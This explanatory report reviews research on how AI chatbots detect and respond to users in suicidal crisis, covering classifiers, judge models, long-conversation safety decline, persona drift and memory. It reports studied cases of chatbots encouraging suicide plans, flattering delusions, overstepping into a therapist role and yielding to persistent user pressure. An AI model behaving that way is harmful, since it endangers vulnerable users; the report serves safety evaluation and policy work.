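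Slang changes quickly, and some users invent their own. One Ash user and the chatbot agreed on a private code in which shapes stood for suicidal thoughts and self-harm scars, and colors showed the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in code, the detector missed the messages, but the chatbot recognized them and offered crisis resources. No fixed list of slang could have included this code, so the detector would have needed the earlier explanation of it in its input.

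Fiction poses a different problem because a novelist's suicide scene and a teenager's disguised confession may use the same words. Anthropic's detector can acceptably flag both because it only triggers a banner, but a developer whose detector alerts parents would have to test it separately on stories and role-play.

Detectors also do badly with teenagers' messages, although the statutes are strictest about minors. *YouthSafe* (2025) presents a classifier trained for young users. In its category for self-harm, grooming and mental health risks, it caught 59 percent of true cases, and 74 percent of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.66, compared with 0.18 for an existing guardrail. It tended to miss young people who described personal struggles or past trauma but no explicit or immediate danger.

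Evidence for languages other than English is thin. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models do worse on mental health tasks when prompted in those languages. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested classifiers on calls in Levantine Arabic. Some models labeled every call as at-risk, which gave them perfect sensitivity, but only about a third of their alarms were correct. Translating the calls into English maintained performance in some cases. An operator could try translation before training a new detector for each language, but it would still have to check that the translations preserve the meaning of slang and metaphors.

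### Detectors and judges that read the chatbot's replies

The crisis protocols also have to stop harmful replies, which requires a detector that checks the chatbot's output. Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and the nonprofit ROOST released a small, free classifier for replies that encourage or assist suicide. ROOST's *Mila's Suicide Prevention Guardrail* reports an F1 score of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples but a sensitivity of about 0.89 on a smaller, handwritten set of indirect and coded cases. The developers say the classifier still needs work on real output.

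Training data may be part of the problem for other detectors. Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, found that self-harm classifiers trained on social media posts were almost unusable as chatbot guardrails because they blocked far too many harmless replies. The classifiers had learned from human writing on a narrow subject but had to judge machine-written text on any subject.

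In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this mismatch by training a classifier, CompanionGuard, on simulated conversations with companion chatbots. It covers 13 kinds of harm, including manipulation and control as well as self-harm. For each conversation that went wrong, they found the first harmful reply. They used the conversation up to the previous reply as a safe example and the conversation including the harmful reply as an unsafe one, so the classifier had to learn what that reply changed. Training it on whole conversations instead raised its false-alarm rate from 27 to 46 percent.

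CompanionGuard labeled 73.5 percent of 857 test examples correctly, compared with 59.6 percent for gpt-oss-safeguard with the same policy. It caught about 74 percent of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 27 percent of acceptable ones. Most of the acceptable examples came from just before a conversation went wrong, so ordinary chats would probably produce fewer false alarms. Even so, an operator could hardly use CompanionGuard to block replies automatically.

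CompanionGuard's labels came from another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, which agreed closely with human annotators on a sample of 390 conversations. CompanionGuard had an F1 score of 0.77 on the simulated test, but only 0.42 and 0.59 on two datasets of real companion conversations. On the first of these, its accuracy was 73.5 percent, while labeling everything safe would have been 69.8 percent accurate.

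Judge models can also grade a chatbot before release. In VERA-MH, a free test from the mental health company Spring Health, one language model plays a user and another grades the chatbot's replies. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge model's grades with those of clinicians. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations on five points, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly and guided the user to human care. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the main judge model and the clinicians' consensus. The four judge models tested still missed 15 to 23 percent of the clinicians' "potentially harmful" ratings.

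An early version did much worse. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), clinicians gave matching ratings only 36 to 48 percent of the time, depending on the subject, and the judge was far more lenient than the clinicians. Spring Health's team then rewrote the rating guide, and in *VERA-MH* (2026) they credit the changes, including narrower questions, with improving agreement. Raters can agree because a guide is clear, even if its rules are wrong. Even with the later guide, the most common disagreement was one clinician seeing best practice where another saw a high potential for harm.

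The simulated users were another weakness. Clinicians rated the realism of their communication at 2.9 out of 5 and recognized the intended level of openness about suicidal thoughts in only 36.5 percent of ratings. VERA-MH may therefore include too few of the guarded users who are hardest to detect.

A judge model's verdicts can also be consistent but wrong. The judge that Lyu and colleagues tested gave the same verdicts in three runs, but it marked 55 of 65 replies that already contained a crisis resource as missing one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it found one in 54 of those 55. Developers who use judge models should break broad verdicts into plain factual questions wherever they can.

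### What "evidence-based" can mean

SB 243 requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. According to the law firm ZwillGen's *California Takes the Lead on AI ‘Companion Chatbot’ Regulation* (2025), the phrase "evidence-based" suggests that simple keyword filtering won't be enough. The phrase doesn't specify which methods would be enough.

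The validation of the Columbia scale, a clinical scale, doesn't extend to a classifier that borrows its categories, because nobody has asked the user the scale's questions. Kelly Posner and colleagues validated the scale in 2011 through interviews with adolescents and adults, many of them already in treatment or in an emergency department.

Scales are also poor at predicting suicide. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Franklin et al., 2017) combined 365 studies from 50 years of research and found that known risk factors predicted later suicidal thoughts and behavior only slightly better than chance. Gregory Carter and colleagues (2017) pooled studies of clinical risk tools and found that only 5.5 percent of patients the tools classed as high-risk later died by suicide. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, told clinicians in 2022 not to use such scales to predict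 suicide or repeated self-harm. An operator therefore shouldn't treat a detector score of 0.9 as a 90 percent chance of an attempt.

SB 243 calls for an easier task, measuring whether a person has suicidal thoughts now. A good study would compare a detector's result with a clinical interview of the same user soon afterward. The tests above instead compare the detector's result with the judgment of people who read or wrote the text, so a user who successfully hides suicidal thoughts is counted as not having them.

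Until someone does such a study, a reasonable standard would be for operators to define their categories with clinicians, have clinicians label a sample of real conversations without seeing the detector's scores, and publish the error rates. The Ash audit comes close to this standard, unlike a bare claim to follow "good industry practice".

The chatbot can also ask the user directly about intent and plans, which a first message usually leaves out. Tommaso Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014, and none found that asking people about suicide significantly increased suicidal thoughts. Those studies involved researchers and clinicians rather than chatbots, but they are a good reason not to avoid the subject.

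### Whether referrals help

A referral works only if the user contacts the service and the service then helps. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Crisis Hotline Outcomes*, assessed 1,085 suicidal callers. The callers' intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain fell during the call. Among the 380 callers the researchers reached again, hopelessness and pain kept falling over the following weeks. The study had no comparison group, and people often call at their worst moment, so some would have improved anyway.

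Publicity for a hotline may save lives. In 2021, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues studied the rapper Logic's song "1-800-273-8255", named after the US crisis line's phone number. During the 34 days when the song got the most attention, calls to the line were 6.9 percent higher than expected and suicides were 5.5 percent lower. But the song also told a story of recovery, which may have mattered more than the phone number.

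The closest evidence on automated referrals comes from a randomized trial on Koko, an online peer-support service, which Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock reported in 2019. The trial studied users whose posts a machine learning system had flagged as signs of a crisis. Some got an ordinary referral, while others also got a short exchange that addressed common reasons for not calling, such as a fear that the police would come. Those who got the exchange were 23 percent more likely to report using a crisis service. The trial didn't show whether fewer people harmed themselves, but it suggests that the wording of a referral affects whether people seek help, and that a hotline number alone is less effective.

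The people in most danger may also be the least willing to call a crisis line. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) cites research on "help-negation", the tendency of people with stronger suicidal thoughts to turn down help. A better detector may achieve little for them if it only shows the same crisis-line panel more often.

California's annual reports will count the referrals that operators issue but not the calls that people make. An operator could learn more by randomly varying the text around the hotline number and comparing how many users press the call button. Such a trial would be easy to justify because every user would still get the number.

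## Simulated long conversations and the decline of safe behavior

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT gives a hotline number when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Multi-turn safety degradation is a rise in the chance of an unsafe reply as a conversation gets longer. If this degradation is common, an operator that tests its crisis protocol only on single messages will overestimate how well it protects the heaviest users.

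### Accumulated risk and true degradation

An unsafe reply late in a long chat doesn't prove that the model became less safe as the chat went on. Suppose every reply has a 0.1 percent chance of being unsafe, however long the conversation has lasted. The chance that 200 replies are all safe is 0.999 to the power of 200, or about 82 percent, so the user has about an 18 percent chance of getting at least one unsafe reply.

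True degradation means that the chance per reply rises. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025), which examines how long models stick to a correct answer under pressure, uses a formula that separates the two cases. Let h(u) be the chance that the first failure comes at turn u, given that there was none before. The chance of reaching turn t without a failure is then

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

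The chance of failure at each turn, h, stays constant if risk only accumulates, but rises if the model degrades. If h rose steadily from 0.1 to 1 percent over 200 turns, the chance of at least one failure would be 67 percent, compared with 18 percent if h stayed at 0.1 percent. A 20-turn test would hardly reveal the difference, because the chance would be about 3 percent with a rising h and 2 percent with a constant one.

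The distinction affects what an operator should do. Making users start a new chat helps if the risk per reply rises with the length of the chat, but not if the risk is constant, because ten chats of 20 turns are then as dangerous as one chat of 200.

Researchers can detect a decline in safe behavior by placing the same test message at different points in a conversation, or by grading every reply in many long conversations. A test that records only whether a conversation ever went wrong can't detect this decline. Tests in which the user becomes more demanding are hard to interpret, because the later messages would have been harder to answer well even at the start of the conversation.

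### How researchers simulate a long chat

The simplest method is to script the user's messages in advance. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) wrote 21 messages from a user who wants help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend and cooking with pasta and an egg. Every model gets the same messages, which makes comparisons fair, but the user can't react to the replies, so if the chatbot asks how the user is sleeping, the next message is still about dinner.

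Other researchers have a language model play the user from a profile that the tested chatbot can't see. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) created 50 virtual patients, each with a background, a psychological weakness and a plan for raising the pressure. These simulated users can respond to the chatbot, but they may push harder than real people would. GPT-5.2 both played the patients and judged the replies, so it could have missed the same problems in both roles. *AI induced psychosis*, a small experiment with 12-message chats, also used one model, Grok-4, as both user and grader.

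A third method replays existing transcripts. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted test statements into psychotherapy transcripts. This lets researchers control exactly how far into the conversation each statement appears, and much of the language is real. However, the tested model didn't write the earlier replies, and a careful model might have steered the conversation elsewhere long before the test statement.

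Human judges can notice things that a fixed rubric leaves out, but they are slow and often disagree. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) had four psychology students rate each reply. The students agreed fairly well on how clearly a model recognized the user's condition (0.76 after correction for chance), but at first they hardly agreed on whether the model had told the user to stop chatting (0.17). A stricter definition resolved most of that disagreement. Model judges can grade thousands of conversations. Peart and colleagues' model judge agreed closely with a researcher on a sample of 80 replies, but it received only the last message and reply of each conversation.

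None of these methods measures harm to a person. *It is the journey, not the destination*, a viewpoint article, argues that people can deteriorate through compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from others, even when no chatbot reply is overtly unsafe. Simulated users do not experience these effects.

### The same message at different depths

Kalinich and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of degradation. They inserted 400 statements, some expressing suicidal thoughts, up to 200 speaker turns into conversations and asked 49 language models and eight clinicians to identify which ones did. The models' F1 scores fell with depth in every model family, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. Eight of the nine proprietary models still did better than the clinicians at 200 turns because they had started with higher scores.

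The team then tested 12 of the best models in conversations of up to 1,500 turns. The content of the preceding conversation, not just its length, explained the decline, and adversarial material caused the largest drop. The study measured only whether models recognize suicidal thoughts, and a model can do that and still reply badly, or reply well without labeling the message correctly.

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) instead tested how five models replied to the same worrying prompts after different amounts of the same delusional history, in which a user comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. According to 404 Media, it tested them at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116 turns. With more history, the replies of GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to get worse, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more strongly. A long record of delusions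 is also evidence that the user is unwell, and some models evidently use it, so language models don't inevitably become less safe as a conversation gets longer.

Sterna and colleagues found a similar split when they sent 15 models one message a day for 30 days, posing as a user who slowly became psychotic. Claude Haiku 4.5 described the user's experiences in clinical terms by day 3, which the researchers considered premature. Claude Opus 4.1 did so abruptly on day 21. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Gemini 2.5 models never did, though they became more emotionally supportive as the user got worse. Both versions of GPT-5.1 eventually recognized the problem but never suggested taking a break from the chatbot. Each model had only one conversation, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

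### The same distress, spread out

Peart and colleagues kept the conversation length fixed and varied how the user revealed distress. Three mental health support workers helped write five cues for each of nine scenarios involving depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. In a depression scenario, for example, the user mentions poor sleep, poor appetite and avoiding friends. The researchers either put all five cues in the message at turn 21 or put one cue in every fifth message from turn 1 to turn 21. Two of the support workers set the minimum response they would expect in each case. The table shows how often the models' replies at turn 21 met that standard.

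| Model | Cues in one message | Cues spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers expected almost the same response either way. A model could score low without ignoring the user. With spread-out cues, GPT-5.5 still suggested some form of support in 71 percent of conversations, but the standard usually required something firmer, such as telling the user to contact a service or setting the task aside.

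The test probably exaggerates the gap, because it graded only the reply at turn 21. A chatbot that urged the user to see a doctor at turn 16 and then simply answered the next question got no credit. The judge was also a Claude model and could have favored the two Claude models, although the researcher who checked its grades didn't know whether the cues had been spread out. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a fall from 59 to 3 percent.

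Peart and colleagues point out that the crisis duties in California and New York cover only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. A chatbot could therefore do badly on most of this test without breaching those duties. An operator that built only what the statutes require would have little reason to look for the pattern.

### Persistent pressure

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three fairly small open models by having a second copy of each play a user who kept pursuing a harmful request. One request was for specialized medical advice and the other concerned weapons. Depending on the model and request, 85 to 100 percent of first replies were safe, compared with 38 to 61 percent of sixth replies and 15 to 44 percent of fifty-first replies.

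Salmani and Lewis graded every reply, so their figures show that the chance of an unsafe reply rose as the conversation went on. Most of the decline in safety came early. On the medical request, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 90 percent safe to 46 percent by the sixth reply and 28 percent by the fifty-first. One explanation is that after a model complies once, its later replies stay consistent with that one. The safety classifier rated the user's messages as less harmful on average in the later stages, while the model's replies continued to get worse. This supports the explanation, though a mild message can still serve a harmful aim.

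The boundary failures that Cheng and colleagues studied were less extreme. Breaches included promising that a patient would definitely be fine, taking on the role of a therapist, and claiming to be the patient's main support. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed to act as a confidential nightly sponsor for a newly sober man who distrusted the health system. The team tested Gemini, DeepSeek-Chat and Grok-3 in conversations of up to 20 turns, ending each at the first breach.

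When the virtual patients followed a fixed plan that raised the pressure slowly, 87 percent of conversations ended in a breach, on average at turn 9.2. When the patients adapted to each reply and targeted a weak point right away, 88 percent ended in a breach, on average at turn 4.6. If the risk were constant at every turn and the overall breach rate were the same, the average would be about turn 7. The timing seems to depend on the user's behavior, so this study is not good evidence that conversation length itself weakened the models.

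OpenAI has reported progress on long conversations, but its figures are hard to interpret. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95 percent reliable in difficult long conversations, but it didn't give the number of turns. If this means 95 percent of conversations contained no unsafe reply, it is a good result for cases OpenAI chose because models were likely to fail them. If it means 95 percent of replies were safe, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 64 percent chance of at least one unsafe reply.

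### Why safe behavior declines

One proposed cause is that earlier turns come to outweigh the operator's instructions. A language model gives different weight, called attention, to different parts of its input. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly from its assigned persona within eight rounds of talking to itself. The 2024 researchers attributed the drift to declining attention to the system prompt. Kalinich and colleagues offer stronger evidence, because repeating the instructions restored most of the lost performance in therapy transcripts.

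The chatbot's own replies may matter more than the user's messages. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) fits a statistical model to delusional conversations between people and chatbots. The user's messages tended to be followed by sharp, short-lived shifts, while the chatbot's earlier replies had the most persistent influence on what it wrote next. This is a correlation, but it fits Salmani and Lewis's finding that models continued to give unsafe replies to milder messages.

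A model's safety may also decline over a long conversation because its developer trained it mostly on short dialogues. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) describes training two sizes of an image-and-text model on multi-turn safety dialogues. Over ten turns, the trained models stayed safe for longer than the originals, whose safety fell rapidly. This training helped, but extra safety training on single messages might have helped too, so the result doesn't establish that short training dialogues caused the decline.

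The evidence for gradual user pressure is better. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), by researchers at Vals AI and Stanford University, covers 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots and compares the effects of small changes to the teenager's responses within the same scenario. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, failure rates for limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and more than 80 percent of the chatbots got worse. Pushback can have this effect in a short conversation, but a chat of 200 turns gives the user more opportunities to push back.

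### Drift from the assistant persona

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happens inside a model. As a model processes text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers had three open models play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard, and recorded the average activations for each. They then subtracted the average across the characters from the average for the model's default assistant. This gave them a direction in the space of activations, and a reply's position along it measures how close the model is to its usual assistant persona.

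The team then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when they helped with coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI. In one case study, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama 3.3 70B, which eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. In a separate experiment, models that had moved further from the assistant persona were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, though the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52).

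The model seems to react mainly to what the user has just written, and the measurements give little support to the slow wearing down that the word "drift" suggests. The latest user message's content explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. Therapy-like conversations pull it away because they contain many emotional disclosures, and practical questions can bring it back. In one example, Qwen 3 32B had adopted a criminal persona and was giving unethical advice. After several ordinary how-to questions, it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

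This is in tension with the persistent decline that Salmani and Lewis observed. The two teams measured different things, though, and a model could return to its usual persona while a concession earlier in the transcript still influenced it. The three models that Lu and colleagues studied were also well behind the leading ones, and none had reasoning training.

### Lost context and memory

Operators can also cause failures by truncating the conversation. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so software may drop or summarize the oldest messages. If a user mentioned a suicide attempt in the first message and the software later removes that message, the model can't take the attempt into account. This is certain to happen in some products, but the experiments above don't measure how often it leads to unsafe replies. The failures that Peart and colleagues found almost certainly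 had another cause, because 21 short turns fit easily into a modern model's input.

Memory creates the opposite problem by carrying harmful framing from one chat into the next. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as stored beliefs or traits swaying an answer that should not depend on them. *OP-Bench* (2026) compares replies with memory on and off, and finds that the language is more deferential and agreeable with memory on, across users with different backgrounds. Suppose a man spends an evening persuading a chatbot that his neighbors are watching him. If the memory system stores "the user's neighbors are monitoring him", the next chat starts with his suspicion recorded as a fact.

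How the system writes the memory can make this worse. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) examines personal assistants that rewrite users' claims as guidance for themselves. The guidance was harder to control than the original claim, and the assistants applied it even to unrelated subjects.

### Which remedies work

The easiest remedy is to repeat the operator's instructions during the conversation. This recovered a median of 89 percent of the lost performance in the therapy transcripts that Kalinich and colleagues used, but only 38 percent in adversarial conversations. *Drift No More?* (2025) also found that reminders reduced drift, and that drift settled at a stable level even without them. Its experiments used rewriting tasks and a benchmark for AI agents, not conversations about mental health. Even an operator that rents its model can add reminders within a day, so it has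 little reason not to try them. They will probably work better for ordinary distressed users than for users who are trying to defeat the safeguards.

Some evidence also supports detectors that track the whole conversation. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that adjusting replies to a running score of the user's delusional language substantially weakened the escalation. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated vulnerable users. It proposes classifiers that score risk at each turn and trigger a safer version of the reply before the user sees it. Risk in those simulations usually built up over several turns, so a detector would often have time to act.

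A detector that reads the whole conversation can show the same decline it is meant to catch, since the models that Kalinich and colleagues tested were acting as detectors. An operator could reduce this problem by scoring short stretches of conversation and keeping a running record of warning signs. Peart and colleagues suggest testing a similar approach, in which the model is given, before each reply, a summary of what the user has said about their wellbeing. They also recommend tests with harmless remarks, because users would soon tire of a chatbot that treats one late night as a symptom.

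Training on long dialogues looks promising. The *SaFeR-Steer* results cover only ten turns and small models, but OpenAI has applied the same idea to ChatGPT. OpenAI says its May 2026 updates included training the model to notice warning signs that emerge over a conversation. It also reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 16 percent in cases involving harm to others, but again gives no starting rate.

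Lu and colleagues tested a more direct intervention called activation capping. At certain layers it replaces the activations h with

h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the assistant direction, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the model is above the floor, nothing changes. If it is below, the formula moves it back up to the floor. This cut harmful responses by nearly 60 percent without reducing scores on four tests of ability. That figure comes from prompts that deliberately assign the model a harmful persona, however. For long emotional chats, the evidence consists of a few replayed conversations, in which the capped models encouraged the user to connect with other people. Only someone with access to the model's internals can use the method, which rules out most operators that rent a model.

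None of these experiments tested session limits, but the timing of the failures suggests that one-hour limits are too long to prevent much degradation. A user who sends one message a minute would reach turn 60 in an hour, while Salmani and Lewis saw most of the decline by the sixth reply, and the chatbot committed a breach within 20 turns with most of the virtual patients. A cap on turns, which Adam's Law suggests as one guard against "degradation", could be tighter, but a cap of ten turns would make the chatbot useless for many ordinary purposes. Limits may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as protecting users' sleep.

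Starting a new chat also discards earlier warning signs, so session limits work best with a narrow memory for safety information, such as OpenAI's safety summaries.

For other kinds of memory, what the system stores about the chatbot's response may matter as much as what it stores about the user. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested memory systems on earlier chats containing a user's mistaken belief. With one system, Zep, later sycophancy fell from 24.8 to 15.7 percent on moral questions and from 8.5 to 3.6 percent on science questions if the assistant had challenged the belief in the original chat. Sycophancy fell sharply in every system if the user had admitted the mistake. An operator could therefore store the correction with the claim. In the example of the man and his neighbors, the memory would record that he feared they were watching him and that the chatbot had found no evidence for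 it.

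## Tests of chatbots on the market with users in crisis

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) is the fullest comparison of companion apps and general assistants. Liao, Lim and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's media and technology regulator, collected 960 conversations from the public interfaces of six products. They tested two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, and four assistants, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. On Character.AI they used three of its characters.

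A language model played six people, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, in 20-turn chats between May and July 2026. In half of the chats, the person had suicidal thoughts but no plan, which clinicians call ideation. In the other half, the person was planning suicide and had a means or a time in mind. GPT-5.4 labeled each reply for seven protective behaviors, such as giving a crisis line, and nine harmful ones, such as agreeing that the user's situation is hopeless. Each reply could get more than one label.

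| Product | Chats with at least five harmful labels | Harmful labels per chat, ideation | Harmful labels per chat, planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 12 | 18 |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 15 | 20 |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 11 | 21 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 9 | 15 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 6 | 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 3 | 1 |
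| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | under 2 | under 2 |

### From ideation to planning

The companion apps did worst in the planning chats, where the danger was greatest. They presented suicide as peaceful or normal, encouraged the plan, or supplied information about methods more often than in the ideation chats. At least one of these appeared in 170 of the 240 planning chats. The apps also offered themselves in place of professional care 5.8 times per chat, up from 2.0 at ideation. Shaming replies became rarer, so much of the harm came from replies that sounded kind. Replika in effect wished the widow good night when she said she was about to act on her plan.

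In several of the published Character.AI replies, the character sympathetically narrates the user's plan back to them, as in a novel. A model that continues a story this way tends to add detail whenever the user does, which could explain why its replies got worse when the user described a concrete plan. The tests can't confirm this because outsiders can't separate the effects of the system prompt, the training and the rest of the product.

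The judge may also have judged replies more strictly once the user described a plan. But it gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini fewer harmful labels in planning chats, so this can't be the whole explanation. Character.AI's characters fully recognized the risk in 62 to 88 percent of ideation chats but only 17 to 28 percent of planning chats. The scoring probably matters more for this result, because a reply counts as recognizing the risk only if it matches the seriousness of what the user said, which sets a higher standard in planning chats.

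Grok recognized the risk in 85 percent of chats but still ranked with the companion apps for harm. The difference between assistants and companion apps was clearer in crisis referrals, which the assistants gave in 83 percent of ideation chats and 97 percent of planning chats, compared with 5 and 18 percent for the companion apps.

Six experts reviewed the label definitions but not the labels GPT-5.4 assigned, some of which look doubtful. At ideation, GPT-5.5 got 2.5 labels per chat for displacing human relationships, more than Replika or any of the Character.AI characters, so GPT-5.4 may have counted ordinary reassurance such as "I'm here". The gap between companion apps and the safest assistants is too wide for such errors to explain, but they could easily change the order of GPT-5.5 and Claude.

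Character.AI had closed open-ended chat to under-18s months earlier, so the testers presumably used adult accounts for the two teenagers. If so, the results on that app show what happens when the age check misses a minor.

### After the user declines help

Many people turn down a referral the first time. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* tested how 17 chatbots from eight companies responded to such refusals in September 2026. A scripted user disclosed suicidal thoughts at one of three levels of severity, answered each referral with one of ten prepared refusals, and then changed the subject to medieval history. The test ran 150 of these conversations with each chatbot.

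The chatbot's first reply contained a referral to outside help in 99.7 percent of the 2,550 conversations. But after the user refused once, eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending outside help in at least half of their conversations. The table shows seven of the 17, including some that stopped most often and some that stopped least often.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Referred again after the change of subject |
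|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99% | 2% | 99% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91% | 11% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55% | 97% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 97% | 83% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 98% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 76% |

Chatbots that stopped suggesting referrals sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. After a user who had mentioned suicide refused a referral once, Claude Opus 5 said, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It also asked whether the user was safe. A clinician might approve of that question but worry about the chatbot's promise to stay.

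Oregon requires "additional intervention" only if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. The refusals in this study, such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", don't express any. On a literal reading, a chatbot complies even if it drops the subject when a user declines help without expressing further suicidal thoughts. An operator following clinical practice would treat the refusal as part of the same crisis, but Oregon's wording doesn't clearly require this.

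When the duty does apply, repeating the same referral hardly counts as an additional intervention. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most persistent chatbot, but it mostly repeated its advice and seldom asked whether the user was in danger. GPT-5.6 Luna comes closer to what Oregon seems to want. It kept recommending help through about eight user refusals on average, and it asked about safety and advised the user to put dangerous items out of reach in 97 percent of its replies during that phase.

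The chatbots almost never addressed people's reasons for not calling, which had helped in the Koko trial. Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a user had refused it, only 2 percent asked what was stopping the user. An operator could quickly add that question to a system prompt.

The severity of the disclosure made less difference than the choice of chatbot. Chatbots kept giving referrals through only 1.3 more refusals when the user stated an intent to die than when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead. After the change of subject, though, they returned to the referral in 68 percent of conversations that began with intent and 40 percent of those that began with a passive wish.

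In all five model lines where the study compared two consecutive versions, the newer version stopped referring users to help earlier in the conversation. Persistence fell by about half in both OpenAI lines. The developers may have trained the newer models to respect a user's refusal of a referral, which would be defensible if the models asked better questions instead, but the study can't show the reason. An operator that upgrades its model should rerun this kind of test, because a test of only the first reply would have missed the change.

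The script counts a chatbot as having stopped giving referrals at its first reply without one, even if it would have raised the subject again one message later. Real people also explain why they refuse, and a chatbot can give a better answer to "I called last time and they sent the police" than to a bare "no." The researchers used developer access with no system prompt, so they didn't test any banner or extra instruction that a consumer app might add.

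### How high clinicians set the standard

Other clinical tests give very different impressions of how good these models are. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, September 2026) tested 125 configurations of 33 models in conversations of up to 20 turns. GPT-4o played patients in 200 scenarios covering suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, along with patients at no risk. GPT-4o also did the grading, and it matched the consensus of clinicians on 94 percent of the items compared.

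The average score for clinical judgment, which covers how a model responds to a risk, was 99.8 out of 100. The average for exploring the risk, such as asking how immediate it is and what might protect the person, was 79.9, and the lowest score was 22.1. No crisis protocol in the five statutes expressly requires a chatbot to ask such questions, although the answers would help an operator decide whether a threat is imminent, which Adam's Law requires operators to do for children. Even pairs of clinicians agreed on the severity of suicide risk only 66 percent of the time, and they often disagreed over whether it was high or imminent.

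K-Bench also casts doubt on two quick fixes. A therapeutic system prompt improved the combined risk score in 24 matched comparisons and worsened it in 37, with the largest gains among weak models. More reasoning improved the score in 9 comparisons and worsened it in 21, though the average change was under one point. OpenAI sends some distressed users to a reasoning model based on its own tests. K-Bench's results don't support that policy, but they don't refute it either, because K-Bench compared different amounts of reasoning in the same model, while OpenAI may be switching users to a better model.

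*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), an October study by the company Scale AI, found lower scores. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations. A language model drafted a list of criteria for each conversation, and the clinicians and counselors revised it. Three judge models then used the criteria to grade 25 models. The best model satisfied 88 percent of the weighted criteria, and the median model satisfied 71 percent.

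In 35 percent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing a crisis, it missed at least one step toward help that the clinicians had specified. The team checked 200 of these incomplete cases and found that 94.5 percent still offered some route to human help and 77 percent named a crisis line or emergency service. Only about 2 percent of all recognized crises therefore ended with no route to help. Most of the incomplete replies would probably satisfy SB 243's referral clause.

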